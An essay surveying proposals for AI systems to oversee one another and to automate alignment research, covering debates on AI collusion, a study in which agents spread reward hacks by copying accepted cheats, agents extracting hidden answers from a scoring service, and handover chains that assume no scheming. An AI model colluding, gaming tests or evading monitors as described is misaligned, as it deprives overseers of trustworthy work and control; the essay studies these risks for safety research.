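Christiano was still not very worried, because training usually adjusts a model after each example towards whatever would have scored better on that example. If stopping a theft would have scored better, training pushes the model towards stopping thefts, and the model gets no credit for a favour the other agent might do in return. A model trained this way should not sacrifice its own score to keep a pact. He concluded that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions" and that nobody had yet made those assumptions explicit.

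Drexler quotes this remark to support his argument, but Christiano's conclusion was narrower. Christiano was discussing systems that try to do well on the immediate task. He agreed that people should not combine several agents with conflicting long-term goals and count on the conflict for safety. He also warned that training might produce a model that pursues its own goals, regardless of what the training rewarded, and such a model could collude. Developers now train agents on long tasks and reward the final outcome, so these agents are further from the case he found reassuring.

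### Yudkowsky's objection and Drexler's reply

Yudkowsky objected to Drexler's argument in the discussion under the 2022 post. He thought it was hubris to expect 20 systems much smarter than people to betray one another when they could all do better by cooperating. Even if people made betrayal look like the sensible choice, the systems could think of an option that people had missed. They would not need similar goals to cooperate. Two systems that want the world for different purposes would both rather toss a coin for it than be switched off. Only exactly opposite goals would prevent such a bargain, and Yudkowsky thought that developers who train opaque networks have nothing like the control needed to produce them.

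He also explained why people would be left out of the bargain. Each system could predict fairly well what the others would do, and cooperate only with those likely to cooperate in return. People can't predict the systems in the same way, so they can't make that kind of deal.

Drexler answered that he had claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so this was not an argument against his proposal. Critics would have to show that no arrangement does, and he wanted "something like a theorem" before anyone dismissed a promising approach. Yudkowsky replied that nobody was going to produce a proof. He agreed that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would surely fail to cooperate, but he thought the useful question was which systems developers could build with current methods before it was too late.

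Drexler's argument does refute the claim that collusion is inevitable. But a developer who wants advice from untrusted systems needs to know that one particular arrangement works, and has to make the case for it rather than rely on the lack of a proof that all arrangements fail. Another participant similarly said that people choosing between research directions need to know which are likely to succeed as well as which are possible.

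Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep fairly weak AI systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to stop somebody else's stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler agreed that this was the key question. He thought systems with focused abilities could excel at engineering design, strategic planning and mock battles between attackers and defenders. People could use them to build strong defences before hostile systems appeared, and to control the physical resources that hostile systems would need. Yudkowsky had spoken of flipping the table, but Drexler preferred "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor", so that whatever strong systems then planned would have limited effect.

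This reply depends on the defenders acting early. One participant believed that focused systems could do the job but expected less careful researchers to build a powerful general system first. The reply also depends on governments and companies quickly deploying enormous defences when many of them may not see the threat.

#### One system that never thinks about minds

Yudkowsky thought that if people had to try something, a single AI that worked only on nanotechnology would be safer than a group of AIs monitoring one another, which would have to think constantly about deception and about how other AIs think. The single AI would be meant never to think about AI design, its programmers or any other minds. If it did, an alarm would go off and people would shut down the whole line of research, because deleting only that train of thought would just postpone the failure. Yudkowsky thought his own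 plan was unlikely to work, too.

The plan is close to Drexler's 2015 idea of a specialist with no knowledge of people. One advantage is that reasoning about minds would be clearly out of place, so an alarm would be evidence of a problem. But, like Drexler's limits on knowledge, the plan doesn't suit alignment research. It also needs a way to detect reasoning about minds in an opaque network, which is difficult.

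#### A middle position

The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) found Drexler convincing about large groups of systems, given careful design. But for two systems in an unrestricted contest, such as a debate before a human judge, he agreed with Yudkowsky and expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the systems became more superintelligent.

He also suggested giving untrusted systems jobs in which bad advice can only waste time. For example, a program that looks for the cheapest delivery route can rule out a whole group of routes once it proves that no route in the group beats the best one found so far. An AI can suggest which group to examine first. Good suggestions make the search much faster, but bad ones can't make it return a wrong answer. Such a job also gives an AI very little chance to send messages to the other AIs it works with.

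According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, by July 2026 he was recommending a council of 5 to 31 centres of power with different instructions, cultures and model weights, so that no single defector matters. A defector here is an AI that betrays people, the opposite of Drexler's usage. The design protects against a few bad members but not against a fault shared by most of the council.

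*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* presents a later version of Yudkowsky's side of the argument on the If Anyone Builds It website. It compares the situation to a city of quarrelling sociopaths governed by a few children, who reward informers from a chest of treasure. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest. The comparison assumes a lot about the motives of AI systems, but a system does need a reason to defect from the others, and people can provide one only while they control the rewards. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* mentions that such systems might come to trust each other by inspecting each other's code. Developers can prevent that fairly easily, as long as the systems have no access to their own or each other's weights.

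### Shared mistakes

People can measure shared mistakes today, without waiting for superintelligence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families questions about how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows or contradicts. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the nine models were really worth, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

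effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. On the main set of 1,000 questions, *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Twenty judges with the same correlation would be worth 2.4, and no number of judges would be worth more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

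When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such questions. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

Using models from different companies helped surprisingly little. The correlation in errors was about 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge, though it covers only two judges of that other kind.

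Some of these errors are disagreements with the average person about ambiguous sentences. People's answers overlapped too, and ten people were worth only 4 to 6 votes by the same measure. But the nine models were worth just two votes on another test, which had definite answers and which the panel got right 93% of the time. Questions about alignment might produce more or less overlap than either test. As a starting assumption, a developer should probably count a panel of leading models as two or three opinions.

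### Cheating that spreads

Contact between systems can also make their faults more alike. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and report a problem if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the expected wrong answer for that input.

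Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions from the previous round, labeled by whether the system had accepted them. When agents saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this mostly to one sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

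Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents and let each agent see the work of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

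This was not collusion in Drexler's sense, because the agents had no joint plan and gained nothing from one another's success. They apparently learned from the record that the trick worked and the system tolerated it. But the result looks like collusion from outside. A developer who tested each agent alone would have seen a fairly honest model, and then watched nearly the whole team break the same rule.

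The details support several of Drexler's conditions. Limiting what agents can see of each other's work would have prevented most of the copying. Starting with a fresh agent also helped. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, even with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

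Honest dissent also greatly reduced cheating if it came early. With one cheater in the record and no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This suggests that in a group of AI advisers, critics should report before anyone marks a proposal as approved.

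Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results give little evidence about how often cheating starts by itself in ordinary use.

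### When copies count as different

Four-fifths of Vaid's agents were sessions of one model, gpt-5.6-luna. In one experiment, a copy of it reviewed the work of other copies and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a model that cheats as a worker can still be strict when it reviews the same cheat. This gives some support to Drexler's claim that one general model could fill several roles. But the reviewer had no way to remove the work it rejected, and 34% of the workers who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

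These cheats were also easy to recognise once a reviewer looked for them. A copy is much less useful against an error that the model can't detect in any role. For example, if the model has never learned that a certain training method fails, making it a critic does not give it that information.

Copies are also the worst case for deliberate collusion. A participant in the 2022 discussion argued that a system may have no reason to betray its own copies, since it can expect them to choose exactly as it does. Drexler conceded that copies give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and that people must sometimes treat any number of them as a single source. He thought some constraints would still work. Copies can't coordinate a plan that depends on new information they don't share. Auditors can also replay a copy with varied questions, so a false story has to stay consistent across all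 the answers.

The same method can measure how independent the critics are. Developers can plant known flaws in sound proposals and record which critics find which flaws. If three different models miss the same 30 flaws out of 100, adding a fourth will probably help little, and the developers should look for a critic with different training or a different kind of evidence, perhaps a human specialist or a physical experiment. People can only plant flaws they already understand, so the test cannot reveal blind spots they share with the critics. This limit matters particularly for alignment.

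## Proposals to have AI do alignment research

Drexler wanted people to ask untrusted systems questions about alignment and assemble the answers themselves. Most later proposals give AI a larger role. In automated alignment research, AI systems think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results, and their share of the work grows as they become more capable.

The main attraction of having AI do alignment research is speed, since AI already accelerates the research that makes AI more capable. Carlsmith expects humans to run out of time if they do all the alignment research themselves, unless alignment needs little work or developers greatly slow their work on capabilities.

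### Amplification and debate

Any plan to have AI do alignment research needs a way to train an AI on work that people cannot judge without help. Two proposals from 2018 address this problem.

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI assistant answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of it in the next round. If every question splits into ten, an answer after three rounds may depend on 1,000 small answers, though nobody handled more than ten at once. The assistant should become more capable while staying about as trustworthy as the person who supervises it. This works only if hard questions split cleanly and small errors don't build up.

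In debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed with Christiano and Amodei, two AI systems compete to convince a human judge of opposing answers. A debater can attack the weakest step in its opponent's argument, so the judge only has to examine that step. If an answer rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on down to 1,000 small claims, three exchanges can narrow the dispute to one of them. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than the truth.

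Neither method was a plan for automating alignment research. But if people could judge answers beyond their own ability, they could also train AIs to do alignment research, and later plans depend on some way of making such judgments.

### Leike's minimal system

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2022 for automating alignment research. He wrote that humans might or might not be able to solve alignment completely. He therefore proposed a less ambitious goal, an AI aligned well enough to help with research on aligning more capable AI. He called it a minimum viable product, the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

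Leike's MVP would not need to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. Alignment research had more ideas than people to pursue them, and the MVP would let organisations get more of this research done by spending money. It would not need access to the open internet. It also would not need to reveal all the information it had, as long as some of its output was helpful.

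The plan depends heavily on people recognising good work. Leike told 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In 2022 he had wondered what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 is good, and that reviewers accept every good idea and 1% of the bad ones. From a million ideas they would accept 1,000 good ones and 9,990 bad ones, so only about 9% of the accepted ideas would be good. Better reviewing would raise that percentage, but producing more ideas would not.

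Leike also admitted that a system close to his MVP might speed up AI in general more than it sped up alignment. He thought that AI would probably automate machine-learning research anyway, so the MVP would not necessarily change the overall pace.

#### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI made this its official plan. Its Superalignment team, led by Leike and company co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had four years and the promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power. In episode *24* of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike describes the plan as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

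The team did some influential work, such as testing whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. But Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and he moved to Anthropic. The plan therefore ended for organisational reasons before anyone could find out whether the research would work.

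### Clymer's conditions for a handover

In 2025 the safety researcher Joshua Clymer asked when a developer could safely stop relying on human oversight. He thought human researchers should aim to make themselves replaceable and leave the problem of superintelligence to the AI systems that replaced them.

Clymer compared AI workers with the people they would replace. Humans also make mistakes, leak secrets and seek approval, so handing the work to AI lowers the risk if the AI workers are more trustworthy and more capable in every way that matters for the job. Developers could test capability fairly directly, for example by leaving two years of safety research out of the training data and seeing whether the AI rediscovers the results.

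Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because an AI might behave well only until it has control. Clymer gave four arguments that a developer could combine:

- The AI workers are not faking good behaviour, and will detect and correct any drift in one another.
- The workers check one another so thoroughly that they could not get away with misbehaviour even if they wanted to.
- AI systems have already done so much research under human supervision that more of it would hardly change the decision to hand over.
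- The workers have incentives to behave, such as payment for exposing misconduct.

He called the system of mutual checks a house of cards (in effect), worth having only as an additional layer of defence.

The comparison with humans sets a reachable standard, but it leaves out some of what makes a human workforce safe. People differ, so a bad idea rarely convinces all of them. Clymer addresses this problem in part of his argument, which requires that the AI workers' failures be no more alike than human failures. Developers may find that requirement hard to meet, since the votes of nine leading models in Kohli's test were equivalent to about two independent votes.

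### Carlsmith's two feedback loops

Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety" is broader than automated alignment research. It covers any strategy that relies centrally on AI labour to help civilisation handle the alignment problem, without requiring radical progress by humans first. Besides doing alignment research, AI systems could secure computers against rogue AI, forecast risks, or design inspections that make a treaty enforceable.

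Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, a framing he thinks he first heard from the researcher Carl Shulman. In the capabilities loop, better AI does better research on AI, which produces still better AI. In the safety loop, people use AI that is safe at its present level to improve safety methods, risk assessment and restraint. They can then safely use more capable AI to improve these further. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

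Suppose we could measure capability on a single scale. A developer's best system is at 10 and improves by 20% a month, while the most capable system it could use safely is at 12 and that limit rises by 15% a month. The developer passes the limit after a little over four months. It would never pass the limit if AI labour raised the limit by 25% a month instead, or if the developer slowed capability growth to 10% a month.

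A reader of the essay objected that capability has many dimensions and that every developer has its own limit, so one careful company's success does not protect anyone from a careless one. Carlsmith answered that he had deliberately simplified. The objection still matters in practice, because a safety loop inside one company helps the world only if others adopt that company's methods or its systems provide some wider defence.

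#### Whether there is a safety loop

Some critics doubt that the second loop exists in anything like the same sense as the first. Better AI directly speeds up AI development, but it helps safety only if someone assigns it to safety research, the research succeeds, and people can tell that it has succeeded. On this view, safety research stays permanently behind, and every gain in capability widens the gap. In the research talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen (2026) similarly argues that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment, while oversight breaks down at scale.

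There is some evidence of a weak safety loop. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned by several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs are not precise, as the title suggests. Carlsmith notes that restraint on capabilities also stalls the safety loop, because it leaves safety researchers without more capable assistants.

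Defenders of the plan reply that safety work would not need to keep up forever. Suppose a company's AI systems are as good as the best human researchers and do 3 million researcher-years of work a year, a fifth of it on alignment. In two months they would do 100,000 researcher-years of alignment work, as much as 10,000 people would do in a decade. But this assumes the systems already try hard to do good alignment work even where nobody can check it, which is a large part of what the critics doubt. Much of the work might also have to wait for experiments.

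### What the companies plan in 2026

All three leading Western developers expect AI to do some of their alignment research, but they differ in how much they depend on it.

OpenAI is the most explicit and puts an automated AI researcher first among its three main published goals. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have the full researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

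The agents still need plenty of help. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI says that the automated researcher could also be an alignment researcher, but admits that it does not know how to get safely all the way to aligned, self-improving AI. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants to direct automated research at new alignment methods and build up safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe) step by step for more capable systems. Pachocki would also slow down, since no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. This plan is more cautious than Superalignment, which set a date for solving the whole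 problem.

Slowing down does not automatically free resources for safety, though. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing capacity used for them fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

Anthropic has begun with alignment failures that are easy to measure. Researchers there give three reasons: public benchmarks already exist for problems such as deception, human time is the limiting factor, and a benchmark is safer to rely on than a person's fallible judgement. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that alignment increasingly looks solvable. He still wants to use systems short of superintelligence to do an enormous amount of alignment research quickly, and he expects a period in which AI does more and more of the work while humans still evaluate the important results.

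Google DeepMind has been less definite. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that AI may take over more safety tasks if automated research speeds up progress. Their main aim is not to build an AI safety researcher, though they say their approach could be adapted to do so. They plan to train an aligned model, using AI to help people supervise it, and then to add monitoring and access limits, as they would for an untrusted employee, in case the training fails. They assume capabilities will not jump suddenly, so developers can test their methods along the way. This still seems to be the company's fullest public statement on the subject, which makes its intentions for 2026 harder to judge than its rivals'.

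### The chain of handovers

Most of these plans have the same basic structure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe it as a series of agents, each more capable than the last:

1. Developers build Agent 0, which can do useful research, and establish that it is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.
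2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on methods for aligning Agent 1.
3. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the work on Agent 2.
5. The process repeats. Humans do less of the research each time, until they resemble a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

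If Agent 1 will help to assess Agent 2, people need to assess whether they will be able to judge Agent 1's research, as well as whether Agent 1 is scheming. Even if Agent 1 is honest, the chain of assessments could still fail if nobody can follow its work.

A handover may also fail harmlessly. If Agent 0 and the humans cannot find a way to align Agent 1, and they know it, they can stop. The danger is that they deploy an unsafe agent because they believe it is safe. In the calculations below, a handover counts as successful if it avoids this mistake.

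If each handover has an independent 98% chance of success, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For a 99% chance that all ten succeed, each has to be about 99.9% reliable. Other assumptions change the result considerably.

| Assumption about each handover | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 98% reliable, independent | 82% |
| 95% reliable, independent | 60% |
| 98% reliable, and developers catch half the failures in time to try again | 90% |
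| 98% reliable for the first five, 90% for the last five | 53% |
| 98% reliable, with one shared cause behind every failure | 98% |

A chain fails when any link fails, so it is better for the failures to happen together than to be spread out. This explains the last row, which may look surprising because shared mistakes are so harmful in a group of critics.

Shared mistakes are still a problem within each handover. Ten papers may all suggest that Agent 1 is safe, but if they depend on the same mistaken assumption, they provide little more evidence than one paper would. Developers might then believe that a handover is 98% reliable when it is 90% reliable, and at 90% the chance that ten handovers all succeed is only 35%.

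The outcome probably depends most on whether reliability rises or falls along the chain. It could rise because later agents are better researchers, or fall because their successors are harder to understand and better at hiding things. Early failures are also easier to survive, since a weak agent can do less harm before someone catches it.

Smaller steps make each successor more like its predecessor and therefore easier to assess, but they also add handovers. Twenty handovers that are each 99% likely to preserve alignment have about the same 82% chance of all succeeding as ten at 98%. Smaller steps only lower the total risk if halving the size of a step reduces its risk by more than half. Clymer suggested this might happen because agents that want to stay aligned would repair small faults before creating a successor. He compared alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle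 after a small push but falls out after a large one. He didn't know whether real systems would behave like this, and agents would not repair faults they couldn't detect.

A developer can also stop the chain of handovers early. If each handover has a 98% chance of going well, the chance that the first three all go well is 94%, and the developer could pause there and use the agents it has. But competition may force it to continue to superintelligence.

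### How these plans compare with Drexler's

The later proposals resemble Drexler's in their purpose, but they usually ask for more capable workers and more trust in them.

| Proposal | Systems | Work | Must people trust the workers? | First alignment success needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 2015 | Specialists that know little | Answering questions | No | No, but the AI that does the distilling must not be hostile |
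| Drexler, 2019 onwards | Specialised or general models in separate roles | Mostly proposing and criticising | No | No |
| Amplification | General | Answering questions | Yes, in every round | Yes, for a weak assistant |
| Debate | General | Arguing before a judge | No | No |
| Leike's MVP and Superalignment | General | Research | Enough for the job | Yes, at about human level |
| Clymer | General | Research as agents | Mostly | Mostly |
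| Shah and colleagues | General | Many tasks, including as agents | Not entirely | They seek it, but prepare for failure |
| Carlsmith | General, narrower where possible | Research, often as agents | Preferably | Not always |

Proposals shifted to general models mostly because the technology did, but alignment research also needs much of the knowledge that Drexler wanted to withhold. Carlsmith agrees that this makes alignment research a more dangerous subject for an AI than most sciences. He accepts the extra danger because leading models have already been trained on text about all of these topics, and withholding that knowledge would require a very different kind of training.

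Proposals have shifted from question-answering systems to agents because a system that runs experiments for days needs tools and computing power. The assistant Leike proposed in 2022, by contrast, could have worked without interacting with the outside world. Carlsmith hopes to give some of the work to systems that each pursue a short task and have no long-term goals, which is fairly close to what Drexler wanted.

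The largest difference is that Drexler's proposal does not rely on any single system being honest, whereas the handover chain relies on Agent 0 not scheming. Of the later methods, debate is the most similar to Drexler's use of competing critics.

The similarities do not show that Drexler influenced these plans. Bowkis and colleagues say Leike, Clymer and Carlsmith inspired the programme they describe, and do not cite Drexler. Carlsmith adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP". He says the diagram he shares with Clymer dates from his own 2024 draft, so even close similarities can arise independently. The evidence of a connection in the other direction is better, since Drexler quoted Christiano on collusion.

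### Whether the idea is circular

If a first alignment success is necessary, AI help may arrive too late to be of use. Critics make this objection in several forms, and it needs four premises:

1. Only an AI about as good as the best human researchers can do much to solve alignment.
2. An AI that capable could also cause a catastrophe.
3. People can therefore use it safely only if it is already aligned.
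4. To align it, people must already have solved most of the alignment problem.

It would follow that AI can help only when people hardly need it any more.

Weaker AI systems already help with alignment research, which suggests that AI doesn't have to match top researchers to be useful. These systems grade outputs, label parts of neural networks and search transcripts for signs of cheating. But the speedup is limited while humans do the rest of the work. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research goes only ten times as fast. That would help enormously, but might not be enough during very rapid recursive self-improvement.

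Research ability is also less closely tied to danger than the objection suggests. One brilliant scientist cannot take over the world, but a million fast copies with access to a company's computers might. The danger therefore depends partly on how people use the system, which leaves room for the sweet spot Carlsmith hopes for. He expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do top-level alignment research, since it would eventually need to align its own successors. This suggests that useful help will come no later than the danger, but not that it will come first.

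People might even get good work from a system that is scheming. They would have to check its output thoroughly, make sure it was not deliberately doing worse work than it could, and keep it from escaping. Carlsmith says that this prospect should scare us and that we should first look for another plan. He would use such a system only briefly, and preferably for experiments and proofs, which people can check better than philosophical arguments.

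His main reply is to the claim that people must solve most of the problem first. He argues that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify as an MVP. If humans could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP and have it help with the rest. They might manage to build the MVP even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence alone.

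This argument is valid, but it compares only the difficulty of the two jobs. Even if an MVP is easier to build, it may leave too little time, because the same ability also speeds up capability research. The MVP may also be only slightly easier to build. Carlsmith discusses the view that any AI able to do serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. Yudkowsky similarly objected to Clymer that even an AI trained to imitate Yudkowsky would be past the point where a mind begins to reflect on itself and becomes dangerous.

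Carlsmith points out that this view makes strong predictions about what science AI can do without scheming. The proofs of autumn 2026 are serious science, but nobody has shown whether the models behind them were scheming, and proving theorems may require less long-term planning than running a research programme. The proofs therefore count somewhat against the strongest form of the view but don't refute weaker forms.

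The objection therefore does not prove that AI cannot help. It does show that the plans need either a first AI worker that is not scheming or a way to contain and check one that is.

#### Those who want human progress first

Connor Leahy and colleagues argued in 2024 that plans to align AI in stages have an "ordering error", because people need to solve alignment before they can safely use AI to solve it. In their view, such plans assume the problem gets solved at some stage without anyone doing the work it requires.

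MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, went further: by early 2024, they believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment until it had smarter people to do the work.

Carlsmith thinks that anyone who wants to forgo AI help with alignment research has a heavy burden of proof. Capabilities researchers will use AI in any case, so refusing to use it for safety would make safety research fall behind. He also rejects the complaint that people are getting AI to do their "alignment homework", because hardly anyone says this about cancer research or coding. If the attempt to use AI fails, it may at least produce evidence that alignment is very hard, which would strengthen the case for a pause.

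He admits that the idea could give companies an excuse for reckless development, make people complacent and distract them from restraint. He also concedes that if the world could hold back for a very long time, it would probably make sense to get as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which for a while would be human. His disagreement with MIRI is therefore partly about politics, because the case for accepting help from AI that people cannot fully trust is stronger if a long pause is less likely.

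## What automated alignment research has shown and whether it can be checked

By late 2026, AI agents had done useful alignment research and had beaten experienced human researchers on some problems. In those cases, people had chosen the problem and a computer could score the answers. An overall safety assessment can't be scored this way, because it is a judgement from all the evidence. Developers would rely on such a judgement at every step of the handover chain, so it matters a lot whether agents that succeed at scored problems can also judge safety well.

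### A strong model with a weak teacher

If AI becomes more capable than people, we will have to train it without always knowing the right answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of this problem. A weak model with 0.5 billion parameters stands in for the human. It guesses which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and is often wrong. A model with 4 billion parameters has to learn the task from these guesses and ideally become better at it than the weak model.

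Success is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. The best recovered 0.23 of the gap, which would be 64.6% accuracy in the example. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel for five days, inventing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. Their best method recovered 0.97, or 79.4% in the example. Together, the agents worked for 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

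The humans only tuned existing methods and spent far fewer hours, so the comparison was not equal. Still, the improvement is very large, and some of the ideas were sensible. One method, which recovered 0.78, checks which reply the untrained strong model favours under several wordings, uses this to estimate where the weak teacher is probably wrong, and trains the student on corrected labels. Another, inspired by minimum description length, recovered 0.68. It trains first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, treating them as the most compressible part of the data.

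The methods did not always work on other problems and models. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and programming problems, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code. When they tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could be noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, but they also say the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

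The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, the most common answer to a question was often the correct one, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted hidden answers from the scoring service by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers recommend testing every method on data the agents have had no contact with, which seems like the minimum safeguard.

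### Ten alignment failures

The problem of the weak teacher is a model of alignment. A later experiment worked on alignment failures directly. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

- deception
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user who is wrong
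- jailbreaks, in which a disguised harmful request gets past a model's training
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document
- power seeking
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then spent up to 48 hours looking for a remedy. In each round, an agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. All five agents could see one another's results.

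The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on each benchmark, which is low when a method barely improves one of them. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the average is 60%, but the geometric mean is only 20%. A method also failed, whatever its score, if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

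The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on all ten when tested on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models also usually behaved better in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These are good checks against overfitting, and they seem to have been necessary, because methods that agents developed on a single benchmark did not generalise.

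The agents reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. In two runs with the full set of tools, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap, so most of the measured failure remained. The agents also chose fairly conventional methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on better answers of its own, following earlier published work.

#### The comparison with human researchers

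Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero after the check for damaged capabilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

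But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the chosen method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

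Human ideas did not help the agents much either. Thirty runs that started from a specific human idea did about as well as thirty that did not, and giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference. In the earlier experiment, agents with different but deliberately vague starting directions did much better than agents without any. Agents may need a push towards variety more than they need good suggestions, but nobody has tested this properly.

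#### A model that trained a slightly stronger one

In the run most relevant to the handover chain, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable (158 compared with 156 on a standard index). This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and it had to reduce all ten failures together without making any significantly worse.

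In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets, and the resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The corresponding stage of training for the open model Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of answers, or 125 times as many examples.

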